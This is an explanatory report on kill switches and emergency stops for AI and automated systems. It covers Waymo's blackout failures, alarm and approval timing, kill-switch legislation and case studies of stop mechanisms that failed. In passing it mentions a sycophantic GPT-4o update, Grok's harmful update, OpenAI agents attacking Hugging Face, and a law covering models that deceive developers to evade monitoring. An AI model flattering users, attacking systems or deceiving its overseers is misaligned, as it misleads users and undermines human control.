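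City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

Nobody at Waymo had ordered these cars to stop. They were waiting for a person to confirm, a precaution from the company's early deployment. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars wait at the same time, they block the streets and each other.

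The precaution also depended on a human team that was far too small for that day's demand. Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders could reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

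More operators might not have been enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith, writing as an outsider, suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Smith also notes that remote help would have been impossible if the blackout had taken down the wireless networks.

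Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The pause stopped new rides, but the cars were still on the streets. Waymo directed them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. At 8:24 p.m. its chief executive told the mayor that trips had ended and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

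A parked robotaxi with nobody inside is in a safe state, but the car has to drive to a parking spot first. If Waymo had cut off the driving software at 6 p.m., every car would have stayed where it was, including in the intersections. The same problem arises with any AI system that controls something moving or hot, or something people are relying on at that moment. Its stop procedure needs a last stage in which the system, or a simpler controller, brings whatever it controls to a safe state.

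SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot continue a trip. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith would arguably class it at level 3, where the car relies on a person to take over, instead of level 4, where it must reach safety by itself. The argument applies beyond cars, because stopping is a poor measure of success if nobody has defined where the system may stop.

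### Starting again

Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo's cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, less than a day after the pause. PG&E was still working to restore power on Monday, and two days after the cars returned, Waymo said it was "now rolling out" software updates for outages. So Waymo seems to have restarted because the emergency had eased, before it had finished the fix. That may have been a fair judgement despite the remaining weakness, since a second blackout on that scale was unlikely in the same week.

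Waymo's freeway service restarted less smoothly. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. Rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In another incident a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

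Waymo and the regulator followed the usual steps. Waymo found a fault, changed the software and brought the service back gradually, but it still failed. A gradual return limits how many people are exposed to a fault, but it reveals the fault only if the situation that triggers it occurs. Construction closures are uncommon, so a few weeks of ordinary freeway driving may include very few of them. The insurer faces the same problem with a fault that affects only flood claims. If it restarts in a dry month, it should test the assistant with flood questions.

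The DMV's conditions for the next return are stricter. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will review that evidence before deciding. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This supervised testing is a sensible first stage because a person can correct the system in real conditions.

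The insurer has no such regulator for its claims assistant, so it needs its own approver for a restart. The team that built the assistant should prepare the evidence but not make the decision, because every day of suspension makes its product look worse. The head of claims is a better choice, since the claims department deals with the assistant's wrong answers. A single engineer may need the power to stop the assistant at night, but nobody needs to restart it at night, so the insurer can require two signatures for a restart.

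OpenAI's case suggests that the approver should see a new test that the faulty version fails and the repaired version passes. Before the GPT-4o update launched, OpenAI's standard evaluations and small-scale user trials looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. It had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it has since begun adding one to the launch process. Passing the old tests is weak evidence that a system has been repaired, because the faulty version passed them too.

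Then traffic can return in stages. Walcer and colleagues recommend this for every change, after a caching setting that Google's engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. Suppose the insurer sends 1% of questions to the repaired assistant, or 1,440 an hour at peak, and staff read the answers. If the fault still spoils 5% of answers, staff need to read 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and 59 answers arrive in about two and a half minutes. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of bad answers and *n* is the number read.

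For a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, staff would have to read 2,995 answers. These arrive in about two hours, but reading them at two minutes each takes 100 hours. The insurer should therefore plan each stage by the number of answers staff have checked, not the number of days that have passed. This approach still assumes that staff recognise every wrong answer, which is optimistic when the answers are fluent and the policies are long.

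The jobs that waited during the stop should also be released gradually. After a week's suspension, the night queue would hold 21,000 files. Releasing them all at once could exceed the supplier's limits and slow the chat, and many would be out of date because handlers had already settled those claims by hand. Staff should remove the settled claims first, then release the rest over several nights, starting with the newest if handlers are still working through the older files.

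## Who decides to stop, and how fast must it happen?

When a fault starts to spoil the assistant's answers, customers keep receiving them until somebody notices, somebody decides to stop the assistant, and the stop reaches every server. The number of requests the assistant handles in the meantime is roughly:

```
exposure = request rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)
```

Suppose that at peak the insurer needs 10 minutes to notice a fault, 15 minutes to decide to stop the assistant and 1 minute for the stop to take effect everywhere. At 40 requests a second, the assistant answers 62,400 requests in those 26 minutes. If the fault makes 5% of the answers wrong, the assistant gives 3,120 wrong answers.

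Cutting propagation from a minute to five seconds would save 2,200 of the 62,400, while halving the decision time would save 18,000. Faster propagation takes engineering work, but a faster decision might take only a written rule about who may act and an up-to-date list of phone numbers.

The formula is rough because it assumes that the fault starts at full strength and that traffic is steady, and it leaves out work in progress when the stop arrives. A faulty release that goes to 1% of customers first exposes far fewer people in the same time than one that goes to everyone at once.

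For rare faults, detection takes up most of the delay. Suppose one customer in a hundred who gets a wrong answer complains straight away. If the fault makes 5% of answers wrong, a complaint arrives every 50 seconds at peak and staff soon see a pattern. If it makes one answer in a thousand wrong, a complaint arrives every 42 minutes. Staff who need six complaints before they suspect the assistant will wait more than four hours, and the assistant will give about 600 wrong answers in that time.

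### How long it has taken

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran for 16 hours on a bad update before the company temporarily disabled it. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok used people's posts on X. The first eight hours were night in California, which may explain part of the delay. The 16 hours run from the update to the stop, so we can't tell whether noticing the problem or deciding to act took longer. OpenAI was slower with its flattering GPT-4o update, which it began to roll back four days after the release began.

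*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of cases. It compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in the company's other cloud services. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, first reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. The generative AI incidents also took 72% longer on average to bring under control (1.12 time units against 0.65). Microsoft does not disclose the actual times, so the study doesn't show whether that meant minutes or days.

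The time to bring an incident under control includes diagnosis and repair, so it overstates how long it would take just to stop the system. Rollback resolved 15.2% of the serious generative AI incidents, and adding or disabling features resolved another 7.6%. Only 14.5% of those incidents involved bad output. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services, which give an operator no reason to suspend the system. The data are also nearly three years old and come from one company.

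Two of the findings still seem useful to the insurer. Engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide, and when a monitor rather than a person had raised the alarm. Chen and colleagues think the two are connected, because alerts from monitors often link to the guide. The insurer could put the stop procedure, with the names of the people who may use it, in every alert.

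### Letting software pull the switch

An automatic trigger can nearly eliminate the decision time. One of the Microsoft monitors that Chen and colleagues describe raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. If calls start failing at a steady rate, the hourly average passes 4% after 60 × 4 / *f* minutes, where *f* is the percentage that fail. The monitor would raise the incident in under two and a half minutes for a total failure, but would take 48 minutes for a 5% failure rate. A shorter window would detect failures faster but produce more false alarms.

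The insurer has a harder time detecting failures, because its servers log an answer that quotes the wrong policy as a successful call. It needs another signal, such as complaints, the share of answers its guardrail blocks, or scores from a second model that grades a sample of answers.

Suppose a second model grades 200 answers every five minutes. It catches every bad answer, but it also wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The alarm sounds when it flags more than eight answers. If a fault makes 5% of answers bad, each check has about a 94% chance of setting off the alarm. But 2% of checks also set it off when the assistant is working normally, which is about six false alarms a day. If the insurer waits for two alarms in a row, false alarms fall to about one every eight or nine days. Waiting for the second check lets through another 12,000 requests at peak.

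Whether software should stop the assistant without asking anyone depends on how many alarms are real. The earlier break-even rule was to stop everything if a wrong answer does more than (1 − *p*) / *p* times as much harm as sending a customer to the fallback, where *p* is the share of requests that cause harm. Before anyone has confirmed the alarm, *p* has to be multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real. If the insurer has one real fault a month, the results are:

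| Alarm rule | Chance that an alarm is real | How much worse a wrong answer must be to justify an automatic stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bad check | Less than 1% | About 3,500 times |
| Two bad checks in a row | 22% | About 90 times |
| A monitor as accurate as Microsoft's | 89% | About 21 times |

The last row uses Chen and colleagues' finding that 11.0% of the incidents raised by Microsoft's generative AI monitors were false alarms. The figure for its other cloud services was 3.8%, but most of the monitors there checked for outages, which are easier to recognise than wrong answers, so the insurer should not expect a rate that low.

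The operator could attach a different action to each alarm. Holding the letters for 15 minutes does little harm, so the first failed check can trigger a hold automatically and wake the engineer on call. The second failed check can suspend chat.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit on checking alarms about its own agents caps the decision time. At its peak, the insurer receives 72,000 requests in 30 minutes, more than in the 26-minute example. A limit of five minutes by day and 20 at night would suit the insurer's traffic better.

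### Who may act alone at night

Requiring two approvals instead of one can triple the time it takes to authorize a stop. Suppose two managers each take ten minutes on average to answer a page, with exponentially distributed response times. If either manager can order the stop, the first answer comes after five minutes on average, but if both must approve, the second comes after 15. At peak, the system handles 24,000 requests in those extra ten minutes.

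Requiring two approvals guards against one person misusing the switch, such as an employee with a grievance who takes the assistant down on the busiest day of the year. Suppose such a stop lasts an hour and sends 144,000 requests to the fallback. Suppose also that a wrong answer does as much harm as sending 100 requests to the fallback. In a real emergency, the extra ten minutes lead to 1,200 wrong answers but spare 22,800 customers the fallback, for a net harm equal to sending 97,200 requests there. On these figures, requiring two approvals is worthwhile only if wrongful stops are at least two-thirds as common as real emergencies. Wrongful stops include honest mistakes, which are probably more common than sabotage, so the insurer should record both.

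The insurer can also deter misuse without slowing anyone down. If every stop requires a named login and immediately alerts several other people, a saboteur is easy to identify. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that railways work this way. Any passenger can pull the alarm, but doing so without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine.

Stop orders from outside need more care. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the operator must authenticate a stop command and check that the sender has authority for that particular stop, since an agent that obeys any plausible request "can be commandeered as easily as halted". The agent should have no part in either check. If someone phones the insurer at 2 a.m. and claims to be the regulator, staff can call back on the regulator's published number. If that takes two minutes, the agent would handle another 4,800 requests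 in that time at peak, and far fewer at that hour.

People who are allowed to stop a system may still not do it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone there could have used. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The case was unusual, and research that Perez cites found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But an engineer who sees an odd graph at 3 a.m. may also assume that someone more senior is already dealing with it.

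The engineer's instructions should therefore list the conditions that call for a stop, such as two bad checks in a row or one letter with a false decision. They should also say that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the system in good faith.

### Is authority or technology missing?

Perez also tried to measure why harmful AI systems keep running, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Perez settled some of their disagreements personally and the rest by a set procedure. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

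| What happened | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it | 506 | 42% |
| A stop would have needed technology that did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents (972 cases). In 340 of those cases, somebody could have used a stop. The other 632 had no usable stop, in 506 cases because legal authority was missing. Those 506 are four in five of the 632 and about half of the 972.

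"No stop" also covers harms that were over before anyone could react. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Weeks later a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. Better switches or clearer authority would not have helped in the seconds available in either case.

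The legal category is broad too. An operator may be able to turn off its own system even though nobody has the power to make it do so. Coders could reasonably classify that as either an available stop or a gap in the law. The two models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against the paper's thesis.

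A rule about deepfakes matters more. Perez's instructions classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because what was mainly missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude's explanations cite this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding those cases leaves 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 58%. This test is harsh, since some of the excluded cases might have been classified as legal without the rule. Perez's milder test reclassifies only the cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and gives a legal share no lower than 68%.

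The result reverses for systems that act by themselves, which include driverless cars and robots as well as software agents. Perez found 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones among these systems, and 51 and 13 for physical harms. These numbers are small, and the models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

The classifications are only moderately reliable. Before disagreements were settled, the models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. The database also misses most cases in which an operator stopped a system before it did harm, because these rarely make the news.

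The study therefore supports the claim that outsiders often lack the power to stop a harmful system, particularly where the harm comes from published content. It is much weaker evidence about operators. The insurer owns its assistant and can turn it off, so the most likely failure is that nobody does (second row of the table). For the letter tool, which acts by itself, the insurer should also check that the technology works.

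Institutions stopped 209 of the 241 systems. Companies withdrew 76, public agencies ordered 58 stopped, courts ordered 41 stopped, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Built-in technical stops accounted for the other 32.

### When a government gives the order

Sometimes others notice a problem before the operator does. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The campaign group wants governments to have their own switches.

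The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want the government to give orders and the companies to carry them out. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. The office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll result measures support for having the switch, not opinions about who should be able to order its use.

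In its June statement, Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It added that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its request for written reasons is sound.

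Legal commentators have made similar complaints. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), also in Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen say it is dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified.

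Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security gives the order, and a company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary must decide within five days, and the order stays in force during that time. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. The bill would probably not have covered the June case, because an order requires a "covered incident" and a reported way around a model's safeguards does not seem to qualify. The Commerce Department could presumably use export law again.

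Some critics oppose any government-mandated switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against cyber intrusions, and more likely to use it wrongly. Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, leaving a false sense of safety. That concern has some force against this bill, which would require a switch without expressly requiring anyone to test it. Thierer's doubts about how the government would use the law are partly an argument for tight limits on its power.

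California's recommendations place more limits on emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that the developer would have to act first and that a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

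Perez proposes that emergency orders also cover cloud providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools, because the operator may not control them.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Perez's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | The agency that oversees the system |
| When | After a defined incident | When catastrophe is imminent or loss of control is a serious risk | When serious harm is imminent |
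| How far it goes | Proportionate action | The least restrictive measure that works | A named activity, with little disruption to other users |
| How to challenge it | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | In court, where a judge could suspend the order | Prompt review |
| When it ends | No time limit | Once the danger has passed | After a short period, unless the agency renews it |

How much a least-restrictive rule narrows a suspension depends on what the operator can do. If such a rule had applied in June, Commerce might have had to explain why an order covering fewer people than all foreign nationals would not have been enough. But Anthropic would still have had to suspend the models for everyone if it could not identify the users covered by a narrower order.

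Spreading the power to order a shutdown across many agencies also has a drawback. In South Korea, according to Perez, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the order must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because no dedicated body is responsible for it.

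Governments also tend to find out late. California's current law sets a high bar for what companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) mentions incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. According to Perez, the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Al Bayan says the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. If the state depends on those reports, it could take a day or more just to learn of an incident. An order would then come far too late for a fault like the insurer's, but it could still matter for a company that keeps a dangerous system running for weeks.

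## Why do stop mechanisms fail when they are used?

Companies that run AI systems rarely publish reports on their own failures, and the few they publish mostly explain why a service was unavailable, not why an attempt to stop one went wrong. The best-documented failures of stop mechanisms come from large software services and one trading firm. These cases show how stop mechanisms fail but not how often, because companies have little reason to write a report when one works.

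Many of these failures began as latent faults, which are defects in the suspension path that nobody notices until somebody uses the path. The insurer would have one if a programmer had mistyped the name of the letter tool's flag.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare filters traffic to websites, blocking attacks and passing on the rest. On 5 December 2025 its engineers were increasing how much of each request its filter could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch that disables individual filter rules.

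According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was normal again at 09:12.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a reliability engineer's blog, describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Staff had used the switch successfully several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a bug that had been in the program for years made a later step crash when it tried to read the results the skipped rule would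 normally have produced.

The insurer could have the same bug. Suppose the assistant copies each letter's reference number into the chat record after the letter is sent. If the letter tool is off, there is no number to copy, and a program that does not handle the missing number could crash the whole chat.

The bug affected only the older of the two programs that handle Cloudflare's traffic, so testing the switch on the newer one would not have revealed the bug.

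The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, but 21 minutes passed between the declaration of the incident and the reversal. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks later, says the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, both in this outage and in a longer one on 18 November. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, had listed "more global kill switches" among the planned improvements.

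Cloudflare finished the repairs in spring 2026. According to its closing report, also called *Code Orange*, most internal setting changes now go out in stages and reverse automatically if monitoring finds a problem. Engineers can release changes to control flags, like the one that caused the December outage, in the same way. Backup access now covers 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a limited set of tools. More than 200 staff practised using the backup access on 7 April.

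Cloudflare (2026) traced another of its outages, on 20 February 2026, to a change that automated a manual task as part of the same repair programme.

Staged release also conflicts with the purpose of an emergency stop. Suppose the insurer stops the assistant in one region, watches for three minutes (as long as Cloudflare took to declare its incident), then stops the other two. At peak, those two regions handle 4,800 requests during those three minutes. If 5% of answers are wrong, 240 more customers get a wrong answer. The insurer could avoid most of this conflict by stopping in stages during practice but not in a real emergency.

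### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to Service Control, which checks whether each request to its cloud services has permission and is within its limits. The code went out region by region without trouble because the faulty part ran only when it met a particular kind of policy data, and none had yet appeared. The engineers had included a "red button" to turn that part off.

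*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control's new code could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out at about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40.

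The button worked, but it took half an hour after the engineers knew what to turn off. An operator who assumes a stop takes a minute should measure both preparation and propagation time.

Google had given the new code a stop button but not a feature flag. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) calls this odd because, in its author's experience, companies usually build such buttons on top of flags. A flag would have let Google enable the code for its own internal projects first. Google says that with a flag it would have caught the problem in staging, a test environment.

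Turning off the faulty code did not immediately restore the service. In the largest regions, the restarting servers all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to limit how fast servers restarted, and the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes them.

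Google (2025) put the end of the incident at 1:49 p.m., but some services took longer to recover. According to Pingoru's copy of Google's updates, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the last was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which serves AI models to customers. It recovered fully at 6:18 p.m., about four and a half hours later.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It also said it would spread global data in stages and make restarting servers wait for random, increasing periods before retrying.

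### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, is now a historical case, but few firms have had a stop failure examined so closely by an outside authority. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

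Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which a flag turned on.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Engineers move the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and do not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code on the router's servers in stages. The new code reuses Power Peg's flag. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks |
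| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails that mention an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff do not treat them as alerts |
| 1 August, from 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg, which keeps sending orders because it cannot tell when to stop |

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

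Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had rolled back the code but not the flag, which created a combination nobody had intended to run.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It did not find that stopping the router was technically impossible. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The main monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show account limits.

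Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using test data on the Monday morning after a weekend disaster-recovery test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. Its compliance review had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which cannot reveal missing controls. At the insurer, the same kind of review could confirm that every listed switch works and still miss the fraud team's tool, which has no switch.

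Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### Six causes, with remedies and tests

The same few causes explain most of these failures and several others. The table applies them to the insurer.

| Cause | Remedy | Test that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has used the switch in this way | Build every switch so that the rest of the system can run without the part it turns off | Turn off chat, letters and the night queue separately, on every software version in service |
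| The switch depends on the system that is failing | Keep a second switch with its own network route and login | Operate the second switch while the gateway or flag service is unavailable |
| A flag is reused or forgotten | Give every flag a new name, and delete it together with its code | List every flag the servers read, and ask somebody to explain each one |
| An update misses a server | Compare the versions on all servers automatically | After a stop, send a marked request to each server and count the refusals |
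| Retries overload the fallback | Limit retries and make programs wait random, growing periods between them | Stop the assistant while the fallback carries a full load, and watch the fallback |
| Staff cannot reach the controls | Keep emergency accounts that work without the normal login service | Ask the engineer on call to log in with the normal login service off |

A system can pass a recent test and still have a path that nobody has tested. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in the London region. According to Google Cloud (2026), batteries could power the building for about five minutes, which should have been long enough for the generators to start. But one of the building's two power feeds was disconnected for repairs, and the controller's sensor was on the live side of the break. The controller therefore detected a healthy supply and never signalled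 the generators to start.

Google's quarterly generator test six days earlier had not revealed the controller's fault, and the repairs that followed created the conditions in which the fault mattered. It took about an hour to begin restoring power, and the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes.

In the London case, the switch also depended on the failing system. A standby controller ran the same logic, so it made the same mistake. When staff tried to change the supply remotely, their command went through the controller, which blocked it because of the same false reading. If the insurer keeps two copies of its flag service, a bug in the software will affect both. A firewall rule that blocks calls to the model's supplier is a better backup because it shares much less with the flag service.

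OpenAI had a similar problem on 11 December 2024, when newly installed monitoring software overloaded the system that manages its servers. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), all its services were down or badly degraded from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. In passages quoted by SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, OpenAI explained that its engineers needed the management system to make the fix but could not reach it because it was overloaded. OpenAI promised emergency access that would work in any circumstances. The SegmentFault post points out that Kubernetes, the software OpenAI used, can already reserve capacity for administrators, which would be a cheap safeguard for an operator who hosts its own AI system.

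An outage at a supplier can also lock an operator out of its own controls. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's check that visitors are human, which was also down. The insurer should find out whether the login page for each of its switches depends on a service that might fail in the same incident.

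A quick check can easily miss a server that did not receive the stop. Suppose this happens to one of the 20 servers running the insurer's application. At peak, that server still answers two requests a second, or 7,200 an hour. An engineer who sends ten test questions, each to a random server, has a 60% chance of never reaching it (0.95^10), so the engineer needs to contact all 20 servers directly.

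Retries can keep a fallback down after the original cause has gone. Suppose the insurer's claim status page normally receives 40 requests a second and fails completely above 100. If every failed request is retried three times, a brief fault in which everything fails raises the load to 160 requests a second, and the page stays down. With one retry, the load would be 80 and the page would recover. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November. After engineers fixed the original fault, a backlog of login attempts and retries made its dashboard hard to reach again for about 50 minutes.

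Google's Gemini app had a related failure on 10 June 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026), rising traffic overloaded a database that holds information about the app's tools. Servers found less of that information in their local copies, so they queried the database over ten times as often. About half of users' prompts failed during the incident. Engineers limited the calls to the database and kept the local copies for 20 minutes instead of 1.

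That was a sensible repair for an overloaded database, but if the insurer's servers kept their flags that long, a stop could take 20 minutes to reach all of them, which would be dangerous. The insurer should therefore store its flags separately from settings that can safely be 20 minutes old.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The six causes apply directly to AI systems, because flags, gateways and login services work the same way whatever they control. The main difference is how people find out that something is wrong. Cloudflare's monitors caught the December fault in minutes because the websites returned error codes, but an AI system that gives bad answers doesn't return any.

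Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, is one of the few documented cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change 34 days later, after users complained that it seemed less intelligent. A bug that Anthropic introduced on 26 March lasted until 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to be briefer, which hurt code quality, and removed it four days later.

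Anthropic began investigating users' reports of problems in early March. At first it could not easily tell them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline. An operator in that position does not know whether to use a switch, or which one to use.

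Cloudflare's November outage included two kinds of failure, both caused by a faulty file that reached an AI model. The model scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. On Cloudflare's newer traffic program, the file caused error pages. The older program produced no errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real people.

Silent failure also makes a rollback harder to confirm. The fault produced no error messages, so a lack of errors after the rollback doesn't show that the fault is gone. Somebody has to compare the system's answers from before and after.

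AI systems can also share a part that operators do not think of as shared. On 27 February 2026, a change to the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud's incident report. Older and newer models were both affected, so a customer whose fallback was another Gemini model would have had no working fallback.

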